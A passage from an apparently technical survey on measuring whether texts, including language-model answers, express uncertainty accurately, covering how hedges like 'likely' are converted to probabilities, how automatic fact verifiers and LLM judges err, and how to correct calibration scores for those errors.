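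Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, tested four ways of presenting probability words to 924 people to see which brought their interpretations closest to US intelligence guidelines. One way put a numerical range next to the words, as in "very unlikely (05–20%)". When a text gives such a range, an evaluator can use it. Petridis and colleagues note that participants in the 2019 study followed the guidelines less closely for negative expressions than for positive ones.

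### How did researchers score intelligence reports?

*Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) scored 1,514 forecasts from intelligence reports. Mandel gives examples in the Canadian magazine *Policy Options*, with the odds in brackets. One report called it "very unlikely [1/10]" that either of two countries would decide to start a war within six months. Another called it "almost certain [9/10]" that distrust would keep a country and an armed group from forming a closer alliance. Calibration and discrimination were both very good across the 1,514 forecasts. Discrimination was better for senior analysts than for junior ones, and on easier questions.

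A follow-up by the same researchers, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, collected 3,622 forecasts, but only 2,013 could be translated into numbers. These forecasts again showed very good calibration and discrimination, but they were underconfident. The size of such underconfidence depends on the number assigned to each word. Suppose 85% of the forecasts containing "likely" came true. The analysts were underconfident by 10 points if "likely" stands for 0.75, but perfectly calibrated if it stands for 0.85. The result also excludes the 44% of forecasts that the researchers could not code, and it doesn't measure how a minister would have understood the forecasts.

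The people who assign the numbers can also bias the result. *Too soon to tell*, a commentary on a comparison of intelligence reports with a prediction market, discusses readers who estimated the probabilities that the reports implied. Their estimates correlated strongly with their own forecasts, so the estimates may partly reflect the readers' beliefs rather than the content of the reports.

### Can the wording reveal a good forecaster?

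Zong, Ritter and Hovy (2020), in *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text*, used forecasters' wording to predict their accuracy without assigning a number to each hedge. They studied Good Judgment Open, a website where people forecast events as percentages and can explain their reasoning. They ranked 2,284 forecasters by Brier score, adjusted for question difficulty, and compared the explanations written by the best 500 and the worst 500. The best forecasters expressed uncertainty more often. Phrases such as "it seems unlikely" indicated a good forecaster, while "there will be" indicated a bad one. Programs given only the text distinguished the two groups with about 70% accuracy.

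Zong and colleagues found the opposite pattern when they compared earnings forecasts by the same financial analyst, whose more accurate forecasts came with fewer uncertain statements. Zong and colleagues suggest that skilled forecasters hedge more in general, but that everyone is more often right when they feel sure. They tested this by checking whether analysts who hedged more had smaller errors on average. The correlation was in the expected direction, but only −0.24 across 19 analysts, which could easily be chance.

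The same hedge may come with different accuracy from different writers. For example, events that a careful forecaster calls "likely" might happen as often as events that a careless one says "will" happen. An evaluator can measure how often each writer's hedged claims are true, but this doesn't show what readers understand by the hedge.

### Fixed tables

The simplest automatic method is to look up each hedge in a table. The ten values in Band and colleagues' prompt come from a 1990 publication by Wallsten. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compiles a table of 115 expressions from four publications, including a 2022 meta-analysis by Vogel and colleagues.

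| Hedge | Band and colleagues | Duan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Likely | 0.75 | 0.655 |
| Probable | 0.75 | 0.682 |
| Good chance | 0.65 | 0.724 |
| Tossup | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Possible | 0.30 | 0.464 |
| Unlikely | 0.15 | 0.198 |
| Doubtful | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Improbable | 0.10 | 0.145 |
| Almost impossible | 0.05 | 0.08 |

The first table gives "likely" a higher number than "good chance", and the second gives it a lower one, so the choice of table can change AUROC as well as ECE. If a text has one true claim marked "good chance" and one false claim marked "likely", AUROC is 0 with the first table and 1 with the second.

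The longer table mixes different kinds of data. Some of its values come from ratings on a seven-point scale, which Duan and colleagues rescaled to run from 0 to 1. This probably explains why "don't know" has a value of 0.43, and why "absolutely certain" (0.92) is below "certain" (0.962). Someone who picks the middle of a confidence scale would not necessarily bet at even odds. The table also gives 0.51 for "fair chance", far above the 30% that the military planners meant by it in 1961.

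Suppose a text marks 100 claims as "possible" and 42 of them are true. The next table shows how the number assigned to "possible" affects the score.

| Source of the value | Value for "possible" | Gap | Verdict on the writer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Band and colleagues' table | 0.30 | 0.12 | Underconfident |
| Human average in Petridis and colleagues | 0.37 | 0.05 | Underconfident |
| Human average in Ulmer and colleagues | 0.42 | 0 | Calibrated |
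| Duan and colleagues' table | 0.464 | 0.04 | Overconfident |
| Average of the 19 language models tested by Petridis and colleagues | 0.51 | 0.09 | Overconfident |

The first four values come from human data. The choice of value affects a whole text's score less if the word is rare. If one claim in five is marked "possible", changing the value from 0.42 to 0.30 adds at most 0.024 to the text's ECE, provided each hedge has its own bin. But a model that often uses "possible" could rank above or below a competitor depending on which table of values is used.

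### Asking a language model how confident the wording sounds

No table covers every phrase a writer might use, such as "if memory serves", so many evaluators show the sentence to a language model and ask how confident it sounds. Tao and colleagues compared such estimates with average human ratings on a scale from 0 to 100. GPT-5 did best, with a mean squared error of 183, or a typical error of about 14 points. The smaller GPT-4o-mini had a typical error of about 19 points.

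Petridis and colleagues asked 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, what probability each of 11 words and phrases stands for. They gave the expressions without any context, asked about each one ten times, and compared the answers with Mosteller and Youtz's human averages. On average, the models put the expressions in the same order as people did and gave similar numbers for most of them. The largest difference was for "possible", at about 51 percent for models and 37 percent for people.

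The models' numbers were somewhat higher than people's for both positive and negative expressions. The difference seemed about two points larger for negative ones such as "unlikely", but the evidence for this was weak. The models were also more symmetrical. Their numbers for "likely" and "unlikely" added up to about 96, compared with 85 for people. Asking for an explanation made most models more consistent with themselves but increased the disagreement between models.

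In a second test, Petridis and colleagues gave each model a number to describe in words, then separately asked it to turn its own phrase back into a number. GPT-5.5 missed the original number by 4.5 points on average. Four small models missed by more than 25 points on average, which is the error they would have had by always answering 50. An evaluator could run this inexpensive test before choosing a model to convert hedges into numbers.

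Single words are an easy case, because the model has no statement to agree or disagree with. Petridis and colleagues describe a 2024 study in which Belem and colleagues attached the words to statements. Models gave the same expression a higher probability when they believed the statement was true than when they believed it was false. People showed a much smaller effect.

This bias can make an uninformative text look informative. Suppose a writer marks ten claims as "probably", and seven of them are true. With a table value of 0.7 for every claim, the Brier score is 0.21 and AUROC is 0.5. Now suppose the evaluator's model contains the relevant facts, and converts "probably" to 0.8 in the true claims and 0.5 in the false ones. The Brier score improves to 0.10 and AUROC rises to 1, while ECE worsens from 0 to 0.29 if each probability has its own bin. All of these changes come from the model's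 information about the claims, not the writer's.

Replacing the facts with placeholders, as in "She probably studied X", should reduce the bias. It also removes context that affects human readers, such as how common or serious an event is. That loss is acceptable when the aim is to compare writers, because every writer's "probably" then gets the same value.

A model that scores hedging can also rate a badly written answer as uncertain. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (Tao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tested 80 models on multiple-choice questions and used a version of Llama 4 to score their hedging. Small models often ignored the instructions or left out any sign of doubt. Llama 4 tended to score such answers as highly uncertain, and many of them were wrong, so the small models got a good AUROC without expressing their uncertainty well. Evaluators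 should record these answers separately.

### Fitting a mapping to human ratings

A third option is to learn the numbers from data. In the study that compared models with human ratings, Tao and colleagues also trained a small language model to predict how people would rate a sentence. They had four large models write answers at five levels of confidence and collected five human ratings for each of 10,000 sentences. The trained model's mean squared error was 51, or a typical error of about 7 points, roughly half of GPT-5's. It also ran locally at almost no cost.

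However, the comparison favors the trained model. For each intended level of confidence, Tao and colleagues kept only the ratings within one standard deviation of the average given by reliable participants, which removed about three quarters of the 50,000 ratings. The test used the 1,622 sentences that still had at least three ratings, and the training data came from sentences with fewer. The small model could learn from these which ranges the filter kept, while GPT-5 had no such examples. The filter also removed much of the real disagreement between readers, so a model with an error of 7 points from the remaining average may be further than that from a typical reader's rating.

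### Fitting a mapping to correctness

Duan and colleagues fit the numbers to something else, namely whether the answers were right. Their method, VOCAL, starts by asking a language model questions and telling it to include hedges from a list in its answers. A program extracts the hedges and records whether each answer is correct. VOCAL then looks for a value $c_i$ for each hedge $i$ that minimizes:

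$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n}\bigl[z_n\ln \bar c_n+(1-z_n)\ln(1-\bar c_n)\bigr]+\gamma\sum_{i,j}W_{ij}(c_i-c_j)^2$$

The first part is the log loss over $N$ answers, where $z_n$ is 1 if answer $n$ is right and 0 if it is wrong, and $\bar c_n$ is the average value of the hedges in that answer. If each answer had only one hedge, minimizing this part alone would set each hedge's value to the fraction of answers with that hedge that are right. For example, if 42% of the answers with "possible" were right, "possible" would get a value of 0.42.

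The second part handles rare hedges by pulling the values of similar phrases together. $W_{ij}$ is the similarity of phrases $i$ and $j$, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the pull. By default, VOCAL measures similarity by the three-character sequences that the phrases share. This is a poor guide to meaning, because "unlikely" contains every such sequence in "likely".

Duan and colleagues fitted the values on 300 questions from each of six question sets and tested them on other questions. With human values, GPT-4o's hedges had an AUROC of 0.41 on school mathematics problems, worse than chance. The fitted values raised it to about 0.60. On science questions, VOCAL's AUROC for GPT-4o was 0.70, higher than the AUROCs of two scores based on the token probabilities of a single answer.

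Many of the fitted values are hard to believe. For GPT-4o on science questions, "almost certain" got 0.677, "very likely" 0.355 and "likely" 0.000. For GPT-3.5 Turbo on medical questions, "highly probable" got 1.000 and "highly likely" 0.008. "Not completely confident" got 0.003 on those medical questions but 0.760 on science questions. The extremes probably come from phrases that appeared in only a few answers, and they suggest that a mapping fitted on one subject may fail on another.

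VOCAL also doesn't guarantee good calibration. Before computing ECE, Duan and colleagues rescaled each method's scores so that the lowest became 0 and the highest 1. VOCAL's ECE then averaged 0.131 over three question sets, similar to several other methods. It fell to 0.028 after they fitted a rising step function from score to accuracy. This second correction also brought all six competing methods below 0.06, including two that had started at 0.67, so most of the low ECE comes from the correction rather than the hedges.

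### Does such a fit just redefine the words?

If an evaluator sets the value of each hedge to the share of claims using it that are correct, the hedges are calibrated by definition. The same would be true of unhedged claims if they were assigned the model's own accuracy. For example, if a model is right 60% of the time when it writes "almost certain", the phrase gets a value of 0.60 and ECE for these claims is 0, but a reader who takes it to mean 92% is still misled by 32 percentage points. If the model became less accurate and the evaluator fitted the values again, ECE would return to 0.

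Fitted numbers are suited to prediction rather than communication. A program that decides which answers to send to a human checker needs the rate at which "almost certain" answers are right, whatever the phrase means to people. Duan and colleagues designed VOCAL for this kind of use, and AUROC on new questions is a fair test of it. But the resulting ECE measures how good the program's predictions are, not whether the text expresses uncertainty honestly. To test the text, the evaluator has to fix the values before looking at the verdicts and base them on what readers take the phrases to mean.

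The fitted values are still useful in such a test as a measure of accuracy. If enough answers contain "almost certain", the gap between the fitted value of 0.677 and the human value of 0.92 suggests that GPT-4o was overconfident by about 24 percentage points when it used the phrase.

Duan and colleagues instead interpret the gap as a difference in what the words mean to GPT-4o and to people. The results of Petridis and colleagues, who included GPT-4o in their tests, make this unlikely, because models that are asked directly assign most expressions numbers close to those people assign. The models seem to interpret "very likely" roughly as people do, but use it for answers that are less likely to be correct than the phrase implies. An evaluator who accepted the fitted value as the phrase's meaning would hide this error.

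### Scoring a hedge as a range or a distribution

Since readers disagree about what a hedge means, any single number simplifies it. An evaluator can instead give each hedge a range, as Kent did, and count an error only when the share of true claims falls outside it. Kent's "probable" runs from 63% to 87%, so a writer whose "probable" claims are true 80% of the time would have no error. This avoids false precision, but it rewards vague words. If "possible" has a range of 17% to 89%, a writer could mark nearly everything as "possible" and almost never be counted as wrong.

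A distribution of readers' values avoids this problem. If $v$ is the probability that a randomly chosen reader takes from the hedge, $m$ is the average of these values and $y$ is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one, the expected Brier score for a claim is:

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(v-y)^2\bigr]=(m-y)^2+\operatorname{Var}(v)$$

The first term is the usual score for the average reading. The second is the variance between readers, which adds a penalty for ambiguity. Tao and colleagues say that both 30% and 70% would be reasonable readings of "I believe the answer is apple". Suppose that half of readers choose 30%, the other half choose 70%, and half of such claims are true. The average reading is 50%, which gives an ECE of 0 and a Brier score of 0.25. But each reader is off by 20 points, and the expected Brier score across readers is 0.29. Writing "there is a 50% chance" avoids most of this penalty,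 but not always all of it, because people often treat round numbers as approximate, as Ulmer and colleagues note.

Good distributions are harder to get than averages. Tao and colleagues mention a 2024 study that learned distributions for 16 hedges, but predicting them for arbitrary phrases remains difficult. A simpler check is to score the text with several tables of the probabilities that human readers assign to hedges. If one model looks better calibrated than another with every table, the comparison does not depend on the exact meaning of "likely".

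## How are claims judged true, and what do wrong verdicts do?

A calibration test needs a truth value for each claim as well as a probability. A study of a few hundred biographies can involve thousands of claims, too many to check by hand, so most evaluators use an automatic verifier. Its verdicts become the ones and zeros in the formulas for ECE, the Brier score and AUROC, so its mistakes affect the writer's score.

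### From a claim to a verdict

A typical verifier starts by turning the claim into a search query. For "Ada Brandt studied chemistry", it may use the claim itself or have a language model write a query such as "Ada Brandt university degree". It then retrieves documents from the web or a fixed collection. VeriScore uses ten web search results for each claim. In *Where Does Retrieval-Based Open-Ended Evaluation Fail?*, Huang, Dai and colleagues (2026) checked medical answers against the ten most relevant passages from a collection of 30.3 million. Finally, a language model compares the claim with the passages and returns a verdict. Huang and colleagues allow four verdicts: supported, refuted, no evidence, and ambiguous (for conflicting passages).

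Comparing a claim with a passage often takes more than matching words. In an example from Huang and colleagues, the claim says adults may take 400 mg of ibuprofen every six hours, while the passage gives the dose as 5 to 10 mg per kilogram of body weight. The verifier has to assume a body weight. For a 60 kg adult, the passage allows 300 to 600 mg, so it supports the claim.

Other designs change when and how the verifier searches. *EAVer* (2026) describes a model that checks a whole response at once, grouping related claims and reusing evidence between them. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (Wang, Khalid and colleagues, 2026) lets the model skip the search when its answer seems reliable without one. The method checks how strongly the model's token probabilities favor "true" or "false". It also prompts the model to explain the claim once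 assuming it is true and once assuming it is false, and checks whether the explanations contradict each other. If the model passes both checks, it answers without searching. If it fails both, it searches repeatedly until it has enough evidence.

### Which sources count?

*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) checked the same biographies twice with the same verifier, once against web search results and once against the person's Wikipedia article. For biographies by an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the average share of supported claims was 35.1% with the web and 14.0% with Wikipedia. If the evaluator treats every claim as certain, the average ECE per text is 0.65 with the web and 0.86 with Wikipedia.

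The source of the evidence also affected how models compared. Amatya and colleagues trained the Llama model with five methods meant to make it more factual. Two of the trained versions scored below the original model when the evidence came from the web, but above it when the evidence came from Wikipedia.

Wikipedia supported only about two fifths of the claims that the web supported, which is unsurprising for people with short Wikipedia articles. But a larger source is not always better. When Huang and colleagues replaced their medical collection with Google search results, the verifier found 17.4% of the errors that clinicians had marked, down from 25.6%. Even authoritative medical websites contained some false statements.

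### What if the verifier finds no evidence?

VeriScore gives a claim without evidence the same label as a false one. An evaluator could also count such claims as true, because nothing contradicts them, or leave them out. Suppose a writer gives 70% to each of 100 claims, and the verifier supports 55, refutes 15 and finds no evidence about 30. The share of true claims is then 55% if the 30 count as false, 85% if they count as true, and about 79% if they are left out.

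| Treatment of the 30 claims | Share that appears true | The writer looks |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as false | 55% | Overconfident by 15 points |
| Leave them out | 79% | Underconfident by 9 points |
| Count them as true | 85% | Underconfident by 15 points |

Suppose a checker judges 55 of 100 claims true and 15 false, and can't decide the other 30. If the 70 verdicts are right, the true share is between 55% and 85%, and the evaluator should report that range. Leaving out the undecided claims assumes that they are true as often as the rest. That is doubtful, because if a language model invents a prize, there are unlikely to be any web pages about it to check. Evidence is probably also missing more often for obscure details, which careful writers hedge, so evaluators should report the share of undecided claims at each level of confidence.

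That share depends on the search program as well as on the claims. With GPT-5.4 as the verifier, Huang and colleagues got a "no evidence" verdict for 26.0% of claims with one search program and 8.0% with another. The share of supported claims rose from 65.0% to 78.3%, so a change of search program could raise a writer's apparent accuracy by 13 points.

### Predictions and opinions

An evaluator can score a prediction once its outcome is known, as Mandel and Barnes did with intelligence forecasts, but has to wait for the deadline. Suppose a writer gives 60% to each of 100 events happening by the end of 2030, and by 2027, 25 have happened and none of the others can be ruled out. An evaluator who scores only the settled predictions in 2027 will find them all true, so the writer will look underconfident by 40 points, whatever happens to the other 75. Claims about the present also need a date,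 because a statement about the world's tallest building can be true when the model writes it and false when the verifier searches.

Waiting will not settle an opinion such as "Brandt was the finest chemist of her generation", but a verifier may still mark it as supported if it finds an obituary that says so. The evaluator can drop the claim or check only whether the obituary says it. Disagreement among experts is harder to handle. Medical studies and guidelines often conflict, and a claim that sides with one of them may be neither clearly true nor clearly false. With a separate "ambiguous" verdict, the evaluator can at least count such claims.

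### How accurate are automatic verifiers?

Recent accuracy figures for verifiers range from almost perfect to barely better than guessing, depending on the task. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) tests whether the summaries that Google shows above its search results match the pages they cite. The verifier agreed with human reviewers on 98 of 100 verdicts, or 95.6% after weighting each type of verdict by how common it was. In both errors, the verdict was too generous. The verifier was given the right page and only had to judge whether it supported the claim, not whether the claim was true. The sample had only 20 verdicts of each type, so a single error in the most common type accounts for most of the gap between 98% and 95.6%.

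Amatya and colleagues audited VeriScore, which retrieves its own evidence. Two of them labeled the same 300 claims using only the retrieved passages. Where both gave the same label, VeriScore's verdict matched theirs on 84% of claims. It was right about 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. The two annotators agreed on 78% of claims, so the human labels were uncertain too.

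Wang and colleagues report F1 scores, which combine the share of claims with a given label that a verifier finds and how often it is right when it assigns that label. On scientific claims, four existing verifiers using GPT-4o scored between 0.52 and 0.58 for false claims, and the version that searches only when unsure scored 0.62. Models newer than GPT-4o can still do badly on difficult material. On 300 hand-labeled claims from peer reviews in *Peerify* (2026), no verifier was more than 38% accurate, although the benchmark's automatic labels matched the human consensus on 90.3% of the same claims.

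Medical answers are especially hard to check. In a sample that clinicians had checked twice, the best retrieval program and GPT-5.4 refuted a claim in only 25.6% of the sentences that contained an error. Huang and colleagues raised this to 55.8% by also counting "no evidence" and "ambiguous" verdicts as signs of error, but then only 47.1% of the flagged sentences contained one. They describe the sample as balanced, so flagging sentences at random would do about as well. When GPT-5.4 was given more time to reason, it used eight times as many tokens, but the detection rate stayed at 25.6%.

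Mistral Small 3, a much smaller model, found the most errors in that test (34.9%), but it was not the best verifier. Its reasoning was sound in only 64% of cases, compared with 89% for GPT-5.4. It often ignored relevant passages or misread them, so some of its correct verdicts were lucky.

### What do random errors do to the score?

An overall accuracy such as 84% is not enough to work out how a verifier distorts a calibration score. That takes two numbers: the share $s$ of true claims that it accepts and the share $t$ of false claims that it rejects. If a share $p$ of the claims in a group is true, the verifier correctly accepts $ps$ and wrongly accepts $(1-p)(1-t)$. The share that appears true is therefore:

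$$r = ps + (1-p)(1-t)$$

Suppose the writer is perfectly calibrated, $s$ is 0.9 and $t$ is 0.8.

| Stated probability and true share | Share that appears true | The writer looks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 83% | Overconfident by 7 points |
| 0.67 | 67% | Calibrated |
| 0.50 | 55% | Underconfident by 5 points |
| 0.30 | 41% | Underconfident by 11 points |

With equal numbers of claims at 0.9, 0.5 and 0.3, ECE is 0.077 instead of 0. The errors shift the share of claims judged true in every group toward the value at which wrong acceptances and wrong rejections cancel, which is $(1-t)/(2-s-t)$, or two thirds in this example. Groups further from that value shift more, so the reliability diagram becomes flatter, as it would for a writer whose probabilities are too extreme.

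Wrong rejections affect plain assertions most. If 95% of a text's claims are true, this verifier accepts 86.5% of all its claims. It rejects the other 13.5% (9.5% true and 4% false), so about 70% of the claims it rejects are true.

A verifier that counts missing evidence as false, as VeriScore does, errs mostly by rejecting true claims. The audit of VeriScore gives the share of verdicts that were right, which the evaluator can convert into $s$ and $t$ by using the share of claims that VeriScore accepts. For the untrained Llama model's biographies, VeriScore accepted 12.0 of 27.6 claims on average. This gives an $s$ of about 0.68 and a $t$ of about 0.97, assuming that the audit's percentages hold for these biographies. A calibrated writer's claims at 0.9 would then appear true only 62% of the time, and those at 0.5 only 36%, so almost any writer would look badly overconfident. The real distortion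 is probably larger, because the audit tested whether the retrieved passages support a claim, and some true claims have no support in them.

### Can the evaluator undo the errors?

Solving the formula for $p$ gives the true share from the apparent one:

$$p = \frac{r+t-1}{s+t-1}$$

For the claims at 0.9, the corrected share is (0.83 + 0.8 − 1) / 0.7, or 0.9. The evaluator applies the formula to each group of claims and then computes ECE from the corrected shares. The evaluator can also compute the Brier score without individual verdicts, because a group with stated probability $c$ and true share $p$ has a Brier score of $c^2+(1-2c)p$.

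The formula works only if $s+t$ is greater than 1. If it equals 1, the verifier accepts true and false claims equally often, so its verdicts contain no information about truth. The evaluator also needs to know $s$ and $t$, and they must be the same in every group. In a small group, chance can push the result below 0 or above 1, and the evaluator then sets it to 0 or 1, whichever is closer.

Epidemiologists have used this correction since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to language models that grade answers. People label a sample of answers, and the evaluator estimates $s$ and $t$ by comparing their labels with the model's. If the sample contains $m_1$ true and $m_0$ false items and the model judges $n$ further items, the variance of the corrected share is approximately:

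$$\frac{\dfrac{r(1-r)}{n}+(1-p)^2\,\dfrac{t(1-t)}{m_0}+p^2\,\dfrac{s(1-s)}{m_1}}{(s+t-1)^2}$$

The three terms in the numerator reflect the limited numbers of judged items, labeled false items and labeled true items. In simulations by Lee and colleagues, 95% confidence intervals based on this formula (with small adjustments) contained the true accuracy about 95% of the time, while intervals that ignored the judge's errors almost never contained it.

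The correction can need more labels than an evaluator expects. Suppose 100 claims are stated at 0.9, and people have labeled 50 true and 50 false claims to estimate $s$ and $t$. The corrected share is right on average, with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points. The uncorrected share is 7 points too low on average, with a standard deviation of 4. The typical total error is about 8 points either way, so the correction barely reduces it. With ten times as many claims and labels, the corrected share's standard deviation falls to 2.4 points, while the uncorrected share is still 7 points too low on average.

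For confident claims, most of the uncertainty about the verifier comes from $s$, so the evaluator should label more true claims than false ones. Lee and colleagues suggest labeling about ten claims of each kind first, then using the initial estimates to decide how to split the remaining labels between true and false claims.

An evaluator with human labelers could ignore the verifier and have them check the text's claims directly. Lee and colleagues work out when this is better, assuming that automatic verdicts are unlimited and that $s$ and $t$ are equal. If half of the claims are true, the verifier must be right more than 85% of the time for the correction to give a more precise result from the same number of labels. By the same formula, it must be right 93% of the time if 90% of the claims are true. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of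 two chatbot answers, was accurate enough to beat direct labeling. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier test.

The inverse formula works better than simply adding the average difference between human and automatic verdicts when groups differ in their share of true claims, as they are supposed to in calibration. In a labeled sample where half of the claims are true, the verifier from the example accepts 55%, so the simpler correction subtracts 5 points. Applied to the claims at 0.9, it turns 83% into 78%, further from the true 90%. The inverse formula still gives 90%, because $s$ and $t$ do not depend on how many claims are true.

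### When does the correction mislead?

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that when $s$ and $t$ differ between the models under comparison, any mistake in them is divided by $s+t-1$, known as Youden's J. A J of 0.7 makes the mistake 1.4 times as large, and a J of 0.1 makes it ten times as large.

Fiedler compared the accuracy of two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, on multiple-choice questions with known answers, using a third model, Mistral Large, as the judge. On biology questions, Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen, but it was 12.7 points behind according to the judge's raw verdicts. Correcting the verdicts with one shared set of error rates widened this false gap to 33 points, with an apparently convincing 95% interval of 19 to 49 points. The judge had a J of 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's.

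Using separate error rates for each model removed the false certainty, but the interval then ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. A refined version of the simple difference correction, with labels for each model's own answers, gave the right sign but put Gemma 14.9 points ahead, about three times the real difference. Fiedler recommends reporting $s$, $t$ and J for each model, with confidence intervals, and making a weaker claim when J is low instead of looking for a formula that gives a better result. Even reassuring values of J don't guarantee an accurate correction. On mathematics questions, the models were almost equally accurate, and J was moderate and did not clearly differ between them, yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind.

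The same problem can arise within a single text if the verifier's error rates vary with the writer's confidence. Suppose a calibrated writer's claims at 0.5 are about obscure facts, and the verifier accepts only 70% of the true ones instead of 90%. These claims then appear true 45% of the time, 5 points too low. Correcting with the usual $s$ of 0.9 lowers the figure to 36%, so the writer looks overconfident by 14 points.

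A remedy is to estimate separate error rates for different groups of claims, but each group then has fewer labels. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) reduce this problem in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* by estimating the error rates and the accuracy together, keeping the error rates within a range that the labeled sample makes plausible. This adds a little bias but reduces random variation. When they divided the items by the judge's confidence, the mean squared error was up to about 30% lower than with the best competing method. For a calibration test, it would make sense to divide the claims by the writer's confidence instead.

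### Why are errors that follow confidence worse?

Random wrong verdicts make a good confidence measure look worse than it is, while wrong verdicts that correlate with confidence can make a useless measure look good. Suppose a text has 100 short claims with a confidence of 0.9 and 100 long claims with a confidence of 0.6, and 80% of each group are true. Confidence is unrelated to truth here, so AUROC is 0.5. Now suppose a verifier wrongly rejects 20 true claims and makes no other mistakes.

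| Wrong rejections | Verifier's accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| 10 short and 10 long claims | 90% | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| 20 long claims | 90% | 0.05 | 0.62 |

If all 20 are long claims, perhaps because the verifier rarely finds a page that confirms every detail, the confidence seems informative and well calibrated. An audit that reports only the verifier's overall accuracy would not show the difference.

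Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, found this effect in published ways of testing confidence measures. They prove that wrong verdicts unrelated to a measure pull its AUROC toward 0.5 without systematically favoring any method, but wrong verdicts that share a cause with the measure do favor some methods. The shared cause they found was answer length. Multiplying token probabilities gives long answers low confidence, and many researchers marked answers right or wrong by counting the words they shared with a short reference answer, which penalizes long answers even when they are correct.

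Santilli and colleagues compared eight confidence measures using seven ways of marking answers, on four sets of questions and four models. When they marked by word overlap, counting the words or characters in an answer was competitive with actual measures of confidence. When a language model did the marking, length ranked last. Language models also agreed with people more than the other marking methods did, on 450 answers that four annotators had each checked. These were short answers to questions with a known solution, so the results don't show that a verifier's errors on claims from long texts are unrelated to length.

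Hedges can cause a similar problem if the judge sees them. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) reports that language models judged answers with weakening phrases more harshly, while people hardly did. Human accuracy was 87.3% for plain answers and 87.0% for weakened ones. A judge with this bias marks hedged claims false more often, which makes the hedges look more informative than they are. Removing the hedges before verification prevents this.

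### How much does the choice of judge matter?

Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Natural Language Generation*, measured how much researchers could improve a method's apparent rank by choosing a favorable way of marking answers. They recorded how often each confidence measure ranked in the top three across their tests. Perplexity, which is based on the average log probability of an answer's tokens, did so in 12.5% of cases when they averaged over several language-model judges and in 44.4% with the most favorable marking method. For answer length, a poor measure of knowledge, the rate rose from 31.2% to 56.2%.

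Even the choice of language-model judge affects the results. With a single judge, the standard deviation of a measure's AUROC reached 0.04, or a margin of about 0.08 in either direction, which is larger than many differences between methods. Ielanskyi and colleagues recommend averaging scores computed separately with several judges and prompts. Using four judges halved the standard deviation, and using more than about ten helped little further.

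They also give a formula for purely random errors. If each verdict has a probability $e$ of being flipped, then:

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{observed}} = (1-2e)\,\text{AUROC} + e$$

Random errors in the verdicts lower the measured AUROC more when most of a text's claims are true. If half of the claims are true, flipping 10% of the verdicts at random reduces an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.74. If 90% are true, the same error rate reduces it to 0.65, because half of the claims the verifier rejects are actually true.

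Averaging judges' verdicts does not remove an error they all make. An evaluator with human labels can instead learn how much weight to give each judge. In *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, Li (2026) combined the verdicts of many judges into a probability, learning the weights on half of each data set and testing them on the other half. Keeping every judge gave better probabilities than keeping only the five most accurate. On one data set, log loss was 0.006 with every judge and 0.013 with the top five. A judge that is right only 30% of the time can be as useful as one that is right 70% of the time, because the method learns to reverse its verdicts. Li's judges chose the better of two responses, so the results may not hold for judging factual claims, especially if all the judges rely on the same web pages.

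Tasks that a program can mark exactly, such as code with tests, don't need a judge. The SALT benchmark also avoids using judges, but ordinary biographies and reports require them.

### What if one model writes, splits and judges?

Using one model for every step is inexpensive and convenient, but the model is likely to make the same errors when judging claims as when writing them. Suppose a model states 100 claims at 0.9, and only 70 are true. If the same model then judges them without consulting any sources, it may repeat its errors and accept 20 of the 30 false claims along with all the true ones. It would then have marked 90 of the 100 claims true, so the measured ECE would be 0 instead of 0.20.

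The risk is greatest for errors that a model makes every time. Such an error gets high internal confidence because it recurs across repeated answers, and a judge that makes the same error marks it as true. Santilli and colleagues warn that using one model both to estimate confidence and to judge correctness could inflate the results, though they expect the effect to be limited if the judge rarely makes mistakes. If the model also converts hedges to numbers, its errors can bias the score again. If it splits the text into claims, it may leave out or reword the ones that would expose its errors.

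Retrieved documents reduce the overlap, provided the verifier consults them. Wang and colleagues' method skips the search when the model's answers from memory are confident and consistent. This is reasonable for checking another writer's claims, but when the model checks its own text, its most persistent errors are the most likely to be accepted without a search.

A judge from another company is safer but not fully independent, because models learn from much of the same text and can share a misconception. Human labels are the only direct check, and they are most useful on claims that the writer stated confidently and the judge accepted, because that group contains all the errors both models share. A sample drawn mainly from disputed claims would miss those errors.

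## Can readers' forecasts replace claim lists?

Splitting a text into claims, converting its hedges to probabilities and checking its facts all add errors to a calibration score. Band and colleagues avoid most of these steps by testing what someone could predict after reading the text. For example, a reader sees a paragraph about Ada Brandt and gives a probability to each possible answer to "In which city was she born?" If such forecasts are well calibrated over many texts and questions, the texts count as calibrated.

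The 2024 experiments used Llama 2 7B, a small model that Meta released in 2023. The results are useful for judging the method, but they provide little evidence of how well current models express doubt.

### What makes a text calibrated for its reader?

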